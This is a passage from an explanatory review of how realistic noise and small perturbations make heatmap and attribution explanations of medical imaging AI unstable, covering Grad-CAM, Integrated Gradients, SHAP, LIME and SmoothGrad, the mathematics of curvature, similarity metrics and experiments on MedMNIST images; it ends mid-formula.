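# How ordinary noise makes explanations of medical AI unreliable, and what this means for clinicians' trust

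## What medical AI explanations are and how they can be wrong

Many medical AI systems that read scans, estimate risks or suggest diagnoses also give explanations. An explanation is anything the system shows its user as the reason for an output, such as a coloured patch over an X-ray, a list of the laboratory values that raised a risk score, or a sentence of text. Developers add explanations so that clinicians can compare the system's reasons with their own judgement before they act. This only helps if the explanation is right, and researchers have found that fairly ordinary changes to an image can change the explanation without changing the diagnosis.

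In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, to classify children's chest X-rays as normal or pneumonia. The network was right on 95% of the test images, and on 96% after the researchers applied JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files, to the same X-rays. They also drew a heatmap for each X-ray before and after compression, colouring the regions that counted towards the diagnosis. The similarity between the paired heatmaps averaged 0.64, where 1 means identical. So a doctor could open two near-copies of one child's X-ray, read "pneumonia" on both, and find a different region marked on each. If the doctor used the marked region to guide a biopsy, one of the risks the researchers name, the difference could affect the patient.

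Those figures are averages over a test set. They do not measure how far the mark moved for any one child, and accuracy can stay steady even when a few diagnoses change from right to wrong, if others change from wrong to right.

### The explanations a clinician meets

Heatmaps are the usual form of explanation in imaging. Systems that work from patient records more often rank the factors that drove the prediction, such as age and blood pressure. Some systems show similar past cases, and some write out a rationale in prose. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) also count counterfactuals (examples that would have received a different diagnosis) and confidence ratings as explanations.

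Nearly all of these are post-hoc, meaning that software computes them after the model has been trained. The alternative is a model simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a short scoring rule. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, point out that a readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the model. A post-hoc explanation may not match the model it describes.

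Heatmaps and ranked factors are both attributions, which give each pixel or feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. Four methods of computing these scores come up often.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of learned filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis responds to each grid, uses that as the grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

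$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $L^c$ is the heatmap for diagnosis $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th grid, $w_k$ is its weight, and ReLU is the step that removes negative values. To get the weight, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the value in one cell of the grid rose slightly, and averages that over all the cells. The grids are coarse. In *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), another project on children's chest X-rays, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, and software stretches it to 224 × 224 pixels. Each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels, and interpolation between cells produces the smooth outline that a doctor sees.

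Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image, often a black one, and changes it in small steps into the real image. For each pixel, it averages how sensitive the output is to that pixel across the steps, then multiplies the average by how much the pixel changed. When the starting image is black, a pixel that is almost black in the real image tends to get a low score just because it barely changes. This is a problem on chest X-rays, where a dark area can be the finding.

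LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one input, such as an image with different patches hidden, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. The copies are a random sample, so two runs on the same image can give slightly different explanations.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. For feature $i$ in the full set $F$, with $S$ running over every subset that leaves $i$ out, the score, as *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* also sets out, is

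$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 10% with no information, 30% with age alone, 20% with a blood test alone and 50% with both. Age adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 25. The blood test adds 10 or 20, so its score is 15. Together the scores account for the full rise of 40 points. With dozens of features, there are so many subsets to consider that software approximates the scores.

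A written rationale is text generated by a language model, not calculated from a formula of this kind. The text may or may not match the computation that led to the diagnosis.

### Low fidelity, low stability and low plausibility

An explanation can fail to match what the model computes. Researchers call a match between the two "fidelity". Markus and colleagues say it requires an explanation to be both true of the model and complete enough to work out the output from the input. Few heatmaps could be that complete, since they mark locations in an image but don't show how the model calculates its output.

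*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found what looks like low fidelity in a commercial prototype for chest radiographs. When the researchers subtly and deliberately altered the images, the prototype's AUC (a measure of how well it separates sick from healthy patients) fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. Experts trying to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. One unchanged heatmap would prove little, because a model can use the same region and draw a different conclusion from it. But when the output changes across a whole set of images and the heatmaps stay the same, it is hard to argue that they track the model.

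Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly in ways that have no medical meaning. Lago and colleagues call it consistency and treat it as the first thing to check, ahead of plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. A stable explanation can still be useless, since a method that highlighted the same patch in the middle of every image would be perfectly stable. The most stable heatmaps in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), a study outside medicine, similarly did poorly at marking the regions that drove the prediction. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* measures stability on skin photographs but does not treat it as evidence that the heatmap sits on the lesion, because nobody had outlined the lesions in those images.

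Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a medical expert would point to. A plausible heatmap for pneumonia covers the part of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see the disease. Few researchers ask experts to judge this. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, counted only 10 studies (8%) that validated their explanations with people.

An explanation can have low plausibility because the model itself is flawed. Some models rely on shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on the disease, and a faithful heatmap of such a model should look wrong. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that heatmaps of correct COVID-19 predictions marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, tubes and annotations on the film. The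 researchers conclude that the model relied on shortcuts as well as on signs of the disease, but they write only that the wires, tubes and annotations "possibly" reflect shortcuts. The weaker wording is safer because a heatmap would mark a wire if the model relied on it, but could also mark one if the method put the colour in the wrong place, and the heatmap alone does not show which happened.

The opposite case is harder to spot. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) tests a model that detects pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays from a different source than its training data. In 15 of the 18 cases where the model was confident and correct, the heatmap centred on the upper right lung. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate pneumothorax with that location, because many patients in the training data had a pneumothorax after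 doctors placed a catheter on the right side. Air can collect in the upper right lung field, so a radiologist who saw only one of these heatmaps might find nothing odd about it. The pattern appears only when someone compares all 18 heatmaps. The sample is small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

The two problems also have different remedies. Low fidelity requires a better explanation method, but if a faithful heatmap shows that a model relies on whether patients have catheters, the model needs retraining.

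### When a heatmap ought to change

A heatmap that changes when noise is added can still be correct, because sometimes the noise changes which parts of the image the model relies on. Suppose a child has signs of pneumonia in both lungs, and the model's output for the original X-ray depends mostly on the right lung. Compression smears some fine texture there, so the output now depends mostly on the left lung, though the diagnosis is still pneumonia. A heatmap that moved from the right lung to the left would be correct. Because the instability is in the model, a heatmap that didn't change would be inaccurate.

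Some researchers therefore consider it a strength when an explanation changes under perturbation. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) proposes a map of the image components to which a model's output is most sensitive. Under deliberate perturbation, this map changed more than the standard heatmaps did, and on retinal scans and chest X-rays its correlation with the original map was close to zero. The paper presents this as a strength because the perturbations also changed the model's confidence and accuracy. It does not claim that the map shows medically relevant evidence, which would require a comparison with expert annotations.

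A fairer test than stability alone compares how much the heatmap changes with how much the prediction changes. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2023) measures both changes and calculates the correlation between them over many images. Heatmaps score well if they change when the prediction changes and stay the same when it doesn't.

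A model may switch to different evidence even when its prediction stays the same. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) gives an example from ordinary photography. A network gave a picture of a bullmastiff a probability of 0.7308 for the right breed and gave an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, yet the two heatmaps were very different. The network is unlikely to have found wholly new evidence that led to the same probability to three decimal places, so the difference more likely comes from the heatmap method. But different internal computations can produce the same probability, so finding out requires a further test, such as covering the region that the heatmap marks and running the model again.

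Factors other than the input can also change an explanation. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) note in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* that explanations disagree when developers modify the model or choose another explanation method.

### Ordinary noise, distribution shift and attack

Noise enters a medical image at every step between the patient and the model. A lower X-ray dose gives a grainier picture, and patients move during the exposure. Sensors and electronics add speckle, archives compress files, and scanner settings or room lighting change the contrast. In pathology, the dyes that make tissue visible are paler on some slides than on others. Unintended changes like these are called natural corruption.

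The skin-lesion audit illustrates the size of change that researchers have in mind. It raises brightness, contrast and gamma (the balance of the mid-tones) by a factor of 1.15 each, applies a slight blur, compresses to JPEG quality 70, and halves the resolution before enlarging the image again. The audit labels all six changes diagnosis-preserving. A change is irrelevant only if it preserves the diagnosis, and some changes don't. For example, a blur strong enough to erase a hairline fracture removes evidence, so the explanation should change.

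Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One underexposed X-ray is noise, but if a hospital's machine underexposes every X-ray, that is a shift. Similarly, a single pale-stained slide is noise, while a laboratory's use of a different dye recipe causes a shift.

An attack is a change that someone has calculated. Repetto and colleagues also ran attacks, in which an algorithm alters each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. Over as many as 100 steps, the algorithm searches for the alteration that most lowers the scores of the top-ranked pixels without changing the diagnosis. The altered bullmastiff image also came from a search. Such attacks show how much an explanation can change in the worst case, but only tests with ordinary noise can show how much it changes in everyday use.

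### Measuring how much an explanation has changed

Three common measures for comparing heatmaps can disagree badly about the same pair. In a hypothetical example, a chest X-ray's heatmap is reduced to one score for each of six lung zones.

| Lung zone | Original image | Compressed image |
|---|---|---|
| Right upper | 1 | 1 |
| Right middle | 4 | 3 |
| Right lower | 9 | 5 |
| Left upper | 2 | 2 |
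| Left middle | 3 | 4 |
| Left lower | 5 | 9 |

The hottest zone has moved from the right lung to the left.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images by average brightness, contrast and pattern. Without the small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. Both heatmaps have a mean of 4 and the same variance, so the first factor is 1. The second is 23/40, and SSIM comes to about 0.58. (On real heatmaps, software usually does this in small windows and averages the results.) Repetto and colleagues note that the field has no established standard for comparing explanations, so nobody can say at what SSIM a heatmap has changed too much. Their 0.64 could mean a patch that jumped across the chest,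 or many small differences in the background.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. Spearman's coefficient is $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. Four of the six zones shift by one rank each, which gives 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. This value suggests close agreement, even though the heatmap's peak has moved to the other lung. The skin-lesion audit also rescales the coefficient by adding 1 and halving the result, so 0.89 would appear as 0.94 and two unrelated heatmaps would score 0.5.

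Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover. A heatmap has no edges, so someone must first choose a cut-off. In the example, the IoU is 0 with only the top zone, 1 with the top two and 0.5 with the top three. An IoU therefore means little without its cut-off, and low values should also be compared with chance. *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques* reports a test in which noise was added to the weights of a small network while the images stayed the same. The mean IoU between the top 10% of pixels before and after was 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the method. Two randomly chosen tenths of an image would share about 1% of its pixels and together cover 19%, giving an IoU of about 0.05.

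## Mathematical analysis: why an explanation can change when the prediction does not

A prediction is a single number, but most heatmaps come from the gradient, a list of how fast the model's output would rise if each pixel or patient factor increased slightly. Two images can produce the same output but very different gradients, just as two hikers at the same altitude can stand on slopes that face different ways.

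### Slope and curvature

Suppose noise $\delta$ changes an input from $x$ to $x+\delta$. If the model's output $f$ is smooth, two inequalities limit what the noise can do:

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le L\,\|\delta\|,\qquad \|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|\le M\,\|\delta\|$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient, $L$ is the steepest slope between the two inputs, and $M$ is the greatest curvature, meaning the fastest rate at which the slope changes. If a model's predictions hold steady on noisy images, developers learn something about $L$ but very little about $M$, because a function can be almost flat and still have many small ripples.

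Suppose a model outputs $f(x)=0.5+0.001\sin(100x)$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The output stays between 0.499 and 0.501. The gradient never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, but the curvature reaches 10. Between $x=0$ and $x\approx0.031$, a difference of about 8 of 255 brightness levels, the gradient reverses from +0.1 to −0.1, although the output is 0.5 at both points.

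Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, approximated the change in the gradient as $H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change to the input and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of the model's second derivatives. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explained the change geometrically. The images that receive the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it can greatly change the gradient's direction while the output stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for smooth networks, the change in direction is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*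 (2026) connects the two approaches by showing that a smaller Hessian means lower curvature and so more stable attributions.

These results are upper limits. High curvature allows an explanation to change, but whether ordinary noise changes it depends on the direction of the noise. Ghorbani and colleagues show this with a model with a single layer of weights. If the noise pushes every pixel in the direction of its weight, the effects add up, and the relative change in the gradient grows with the number of pixels. Random noise pushes some pixels one way and some the other, so most of the effect cancels. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels with weights of equal size, noise aligned with the weights has 224 times the effect of typical random noise of the same strength.

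Random noise still had a large effect in their experiments. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly moved each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels. For all three explanation methods they tried, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed little, though, so a person looking at the coloured region might not have noticed. These photographs were of everyday objects, but Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that explanations for blood-smear images also degrade under plausible noise while predictions stay accurate.

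The single-layer model also has a limit that is easy to miss. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use it to derive a bound. If $f(x)=h(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $h$ is a smooth curve, the gradient changes by at most

$$\sup|h''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|\delta\|$$

But the gradient of this model is always a multiple of $w$. Noise can therefore make the whole heatmap stronger or weaker, but it can't move the hottest point. The model needs at least two competing units for that point to move.

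### Why the gradients of common networks jump

Most image networks contain ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, so the graph of each unit is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A network of these units divides the space of possible images into a very large number of regions. Within a region, each unit stays either on or off, and the network is a single linear formula with a constant gradient. When noise moves an image across a border, at least one unit switches and a different formula applies. The two formulas agree at the border, so the output doesn't jump, but the gradient usually does.

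The curvature is therefore zero inside each region and infinite at the borders, so no finite $M$ holds for an image and its noisy copy if a border lies between them. To get a finite bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which rounds off ReLU's corner. Their bound is proportional to $\beta$, so it goes to infinity as $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU.

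This problem is worse in deeper networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of attribution methods, describes an effect called gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients at neighbouring inputs become almost unrelated, like white noise.

### Two redundant signs of disease

The function $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ is about the simplest function with such a border. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of two signs of the same disease, such as shadowing in the right lung and in the left lung. Suppose the model outputs the larger value as its risk score. In one X-ray the signs measure (0.50, 0.49). In a second X-ray of the same patient, noise changes them to (0.49, 0.50). The output is 0.50 both times, but the explanations differ.

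| Method | Scores for (right, left) before noise | Scores after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (0.50, 0) | (0, 0.50) |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.255, 0.245) | (0.245, 0.255) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

In the first X-ray the right lung has the higher value, so a slight rise there raises the output by the same amount, while a slight rise in the left lung does not change it. The gradient is (1, 0). In the second X-ray the left lung has the higher value, so the gradient is (0, 1). Both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues diagram the same kind of flip for a two-input classifier, and they conclude that the method works correctly and the fragility is in the network.

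A correct gradient can still mislead. If the right lung were clear, the risk score would fall only to 0.49, but a clinician who saw only that lung marked might think that the score depended on it. Covering the marked region, a common way to check a heatmap, gives the opposite wrong impression. The score falls by 0.01 when the right lung is covered and does not change when the left lung is covered, so neither lung seems to matter.

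The example depends on a near tie between the two signs. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects each sign separately, the gradient flips in about 24% of repeat X-rays. If the signs are 0.50 and 0.45 instead, it flips in about 1 in 5,000. A real network has so many units that some will be close to a tie for almost any image, but a single unit may contribute little to the heatmap. The example proves that steady outputs don't guarantee steady explanations, but it doesn't establish how often a particular medical model will have the problem.

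The two signs swap order in all four rows of the table. The Shapley values barely change, but a screen that listed only the top factor would show the right lung for one X-ray and the left lung for the other.

### Where noise enters each method

Noise changes gradient-based explanations more when the model's curvature is high. Methods that compare outputs are sensitive mainly to the model's slope, which usually causes much less instability, but they involve other choices that can change the result.

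**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017. The weight it gives to each grid $A^k$ is an average of gradients:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $y^c$ is the score for the diagnosis and $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Noise can enter through the grids and through these channel weights. How much it affects the weights depends on the layers that come after the grids. In many networks, including the common ResNet family, the model simply averages each grid and passes the averages to one linear layer. The weights are then constants, and only the grids can change. VGG16, the type of network that Repetto and colleagues trained, has further ReLU layers after the grids in its standard form, so its weights can jump.

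Suppose one grid is active over the right lung and has an average of 0.50, while another is active over the left lung and has an average of 0.49. If the later layers take the larger average, the first grid gets a weight of $1/Z$ and the second gets 0, so the heatmap colours only the right lung. If noise swaps the two averages, the heatmap colours only the left lung.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed this method in 2017, partly because a gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ the output rises by 0.993, but at $x=1$ the curve has levelled off and the gradient is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along the whole path from a baseline $x'$:

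$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness, which fixes the total but not how the method divides it. In the lung example the total is 0.50 before and after the noise, but all of it moves from one lung to the other. Averaging the gradients along the path doesn't prevent this, because the straight path from (0, 0) to (0.50, 0.49) stays on one side of the border and the path to (0.49, 0.50) stays on the other. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients among the methods whose scores change continuously with the input, which is true for smooth functions but not for this one.

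A different baseline removes the flip, even with the same model and noise. With the baseline (0.30, 0), the scores are (0.20, 0) before the noise and about (0.184, 0.016) after it, because the path to the noisy input crosses the border only near its end. So a stability result for Integrated Gradients applies only to the baseline the researchers used.

An explanation can also change when the input data are shifted in a way that doesn't affect the model's predictions. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. They then made a second version for pixels that ran from −1 to 0, adjusting the first layer to cancel the shift exactly. Both versions had the same outputs and gradients, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different heatmaps for the two. A baseline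 of black pixels fixed this, because the value for black shifted with the data. When they instead added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again cancelled it inside the network, the black baseline failed too. Software often rescales pixel values before a model receives them, so a developer could cause this kind of error accidentally.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, based on a rule that Shapley published in 1953. The rule needs the model's output when only some features are known, but a model can't run with missing inputs. Software usually fills the gaps with values from a background sample of other patients:

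$$f(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $x_S$ holds the patient's own values for the features in $S$, and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds the background values for the rest. In the lung example with a background of zeros, the right lung adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, which averages to 0.255. The left lung adds 0.49 or 0, which averages to 0.245. No gradient appears in this calculation. If the slope of the model is at most $L$, noise $\delta$ can change each score by at most $2L\|\delta\|$, so the scores can't jump while the background stays the same.

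The background sample can change the scores a great deal, though. If the background is one patient with no sign in the right lung and a sign of 0.60 in the left, the scores for the first X-ray become 0.005 and −0.105. The left lung now appears to lower the risk, because it looks better than the background patient's. Some of the mixed cases may also be unrealistic. If the two signs always occur together in the training data, the model was never trained on a patient with (0.50, 0), and its output there is an extrapolation. Sarpong and Commey point out that the scores then depend partly on the model's output for inputs that don't occur.

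**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. For images, software first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It then fits the simple formula $g$ to the model's outputs for the masked images $x_z$, where each random mask $z$ hides some of the patches:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_z\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for masked images that are closer to the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the formula simple. Noise in the image can affect the first step, since a few changed pixels may move the borders between patches. The random masks add further variation.

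An explanation also depends on the colour used to cover the hidden parts of an image. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that was enough for a network to recognise an object, and covered the rest of the image with various values. For a photograph of an ibex, changing the value moved the explanation to entirely different parts of the picture, and none of the explanations they show for these values overlapped the animal. They found no value that was consistently best across three networks and three sets of photographs. On an X-ray, black can look like air and white like bone, so X-rays probably have no neutral value either.

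### Different explanations for an unchanged image

The lung example shows how LIME's random masks can change its scores even when the image stays the same. If LIME uses all four possible masks with equal weight and no penalty, its scores match the Shapley values, 0.255 and 0.245. If the draw misses the mask that leaves only the left lung visible, the best fit is (0.50, 0), and if it misses the one that leaves only the right lung visible, the best fit is (0.01, 0.49). A program would rarely miss a mask with only two features, but an image with 50 patches has about $10^{15}$ possible masks, and LIME typically tries around 1,000.

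In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured the effect on 100 everyday photographs. They ran each method 10 times per photograph, with the same superpixels but new random masks, and compared how the runs ranked the 10 patches with the largest average weights. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Standard LIME, which covers each patch with its average colour, scored 0.889. LIME-G, which fills the hidden patches using an older image-generating model, scored 0.723. LILI, the researchers' own version, uses a newer generator and scored 0.852.

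For 10 runs, these values correspond to an average rank correlation between pairs of runs of about 0.88 for LIME, 0.69 for LIME-G and 0.84 for LILI. The test covered only the patches with the largest average weights, and patches with small weights would probably agree less. This variation between runs also affects how to interpret experiments with noise. If a researcher compresses an image and finds a rank correlation of 0.85 between the LIME explanations before and after, most of the difference may come from variation between LIME runs rather than from compression. The researcher would need to run LIME several times on the original image to find out.

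SHAP has a similar problem when there are too many features for an exact calculation. One common approach draws random orderings of the features and averages what each feature adds. In the lung example, an ordering with the right lung first gives 0.50 to the right lung and 0 to the left, while one with the left lung first gives 0.01 to the right and 0.49 to the left. After 100 random orderings, the program would rank the left lung above the right in about 38% of runs, even though the exact scores put the right lung first. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

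Some methods don't have this kind of variation. Grad-CAM involves no random draw, and neither does Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, so both give the same result each time on the same image. For decision trees, which many models for patient records use, one version of SHAP calculates the values exactly. But a method that gives the same result each time on one file can still give a very different one when noise changes the input, as the flip in Integrated Gradients shows.

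### What smoothing buys and what it costs

One response to unstable gradients is to average them. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes $N$ copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

$$\text{SG}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_n),\qquad \varepsilon_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

In the first X-ray of the lung example, each copy has a gradient of (1, 0) if the right lung is still higher after the added noise, and (0, 1) if the left lung is. With $\sigma=0.1$, the right lung is higher in about 53% of copies, so the average gradient is about (0.53, 0.47). In the second X-ray the shares are reversed, so the average changes only slightly, to about (0.47, 0.53), instead of flipping from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

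Sarpong and Commey explain that, with enough noisy copies, the average gradient is the gradient of a different function, whose value at each point is the model's average output over the noisy inputs around it. For the first X-ray, that function has a value of 0.55, while the model's own output is 0.50. The explanation is therefore stable partly because it describes a smoother function than the one that produced the prediction. Many heatmaps instead average the absolute values of the gradients, and that average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

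How serious this is depends on what the clinician wants to know. With two redundant signs, (0.53, 0.47) is arguably a better description of the patient than (1, 0), because both lungs show disease. Sarpong and Commey also cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that, under certain conditions, smoothing an explanation can make it more stable without reducing its fidelity. Fidelity in that result is averaged over inputs near the original image, so an explanation with high fidelity may still be wrong about the image itself.

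Adding more noise makes SmoothGrad's scores more stable, but the result then draws on inputs that look less like the patient. With $\sigma=0.01$, the scores in the example still change a lot, from (0.76, 0.24) to (0.24, 0.76). Because the noise is random, the scores also vary from run to run. With 50 copies, the first score varies by about 0.07, which is more than the 0.06 gap between the two lungs. SmoothGrad doesn't fix problems in the underlying method either. When Kindermans and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, the heatmaps for their two equivalent networks still differed.

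Dombrowski and colleagues suggest replacing ReLU with softplus only when calculating the explanation. This takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. They prove that the two methods are equivalent for a network with one layer, and they find that the heatmaps look similar for deeper networks. As with SmoothGrad, the explanation describes a smoothed version of the model.

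Developers can avoid this mismatch by making the model itself smoother, but they may lose accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, both alone and with a blurring step added inside the network. On ImageNette, a set of everyday photographs, accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training, and 66.6% with adversarial training and blurring. Few hospitals would accept a loss that large for a steadier heatmap, although the size of the loss depends on how strongly the training images are altered.

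Adversarial training also made one measure of stability worse. Heatmaps became more alike when the researchers added random noise to the images, but they changed more relative to the change in the model's raw scores. On small pictures of clothing, this ratio (lower is better) rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for plain gradients, and blurring brought it down to 11.77. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, which goes up if the scores become steadier by a larger proportion than the heatmaps do. Even so, the result fits the argument about slope and curvature, because training a model to hold its predictions steady doesn't directly control how its gradient varies.

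### Stability is necessary but not sufficient

A doctor can't use a mark on a heatmap to place a biopsy if the mark moves between two X-rays taken a minute apart. This is true even when both heatmaps are faithful to the model, as the two gradients in the lung example are. An explanation that guides a decision about a patient therefore has to be stable under changes that have no medical meaning.

But a program that gave (0.5, 0.5) for every patient would be perfectly stable, and SmoothGrad approaches that program as its noise grows. With $\sigma=10$, a patient with a sign of 0.90 in the right lung and nothing in the left gets scores of about (0.53, 0.47), the same to two decimals as the patient with disease in both lungs got with $\sigma=0.1$. Some published methods have a related fault. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, for example, look much the same after researchers replace the network's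 weights with random numbers.

The experiment by Lindl and colleagues suggests that choosing the most stable method can mean choosing a worse explanation. They also cropped each photograph to the region a method marked and checked whether the network still recognised the object, giving smaller crops better scores. Standard LIME was the most repeatable of the three methods but had the worst average score, −1.625 (lower is better). LILI scored between −1.692 and −1.816, depending on its settings. The gap is small compared with the spread between photographs, so it is weak evidence that LILI gives better explanations, but LIME's higher concordance is not evidence that its explanations are better.

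## Experiments that add realistic noise to medical images

The mathematics limits how much noise can change an explanation, but experiments are needed to measure how much it usually does. Most researchers take a trained model and a set of test images, and make a noisy copy of each image. They run the model on both versions, compute an explanation for each, and measure how similar the two explanations are. They also compare the model's accuracy on the original and noisy images.

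### Eight networks, ten methods and three kinds of noise

Repetto and colleagues ran one of the broadest experiments of this kind. They tested on 2,005 photographs of skin lesions, 624 children's chest X-rays and 1,000 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image the layers of the retina. The images, each 224 × 224 pixels, came from MedMNIST, a public set of standardised medical image collections.

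Four of the eight networks were convolutional: ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and the newer ConvNeXt. The other four (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT) were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how much information each patch should take from the others. Each of the eight networks classified 91% to 95% of the original images correctly.

The researchers tried eight explanation methods on the convolutional networks. Grad-CAM and its variants Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM draw coarse heatmaps from a late layer. The other five score individual pixels: the plain gradient (called Saliency), the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value (Input × Gradient), Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a baseline image. For the transformers, they used AttnLRP and LibraGrad, two methods adapted to that design. With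 three kinds of noise, this gave 120 combinations of network, method and noise for each collection of images.

The noise consisted of reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle (a grainy pattern). The software for adding it came from *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), which introduced corrupted versions of the MedMNIST images to test classifiers.

Repetto and colleagues compared heatmaps in three ways. One was SSIM. Another was the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels, where lower is better. They designed the third, spatial agreement, because a heatmap that shifts by a pixel or two still marks the same place in the body. They average each heatmap over small neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels, scale it so that its values add up to 1, and calculate

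$$1-\text{JSD}=1-\frac12\sum_i\left[D_a(i)\log_2\frac{D_a(i)}{M(i)}+D_b(i)\log_2\frac{D_b(i)}{M(i)}\right]$$

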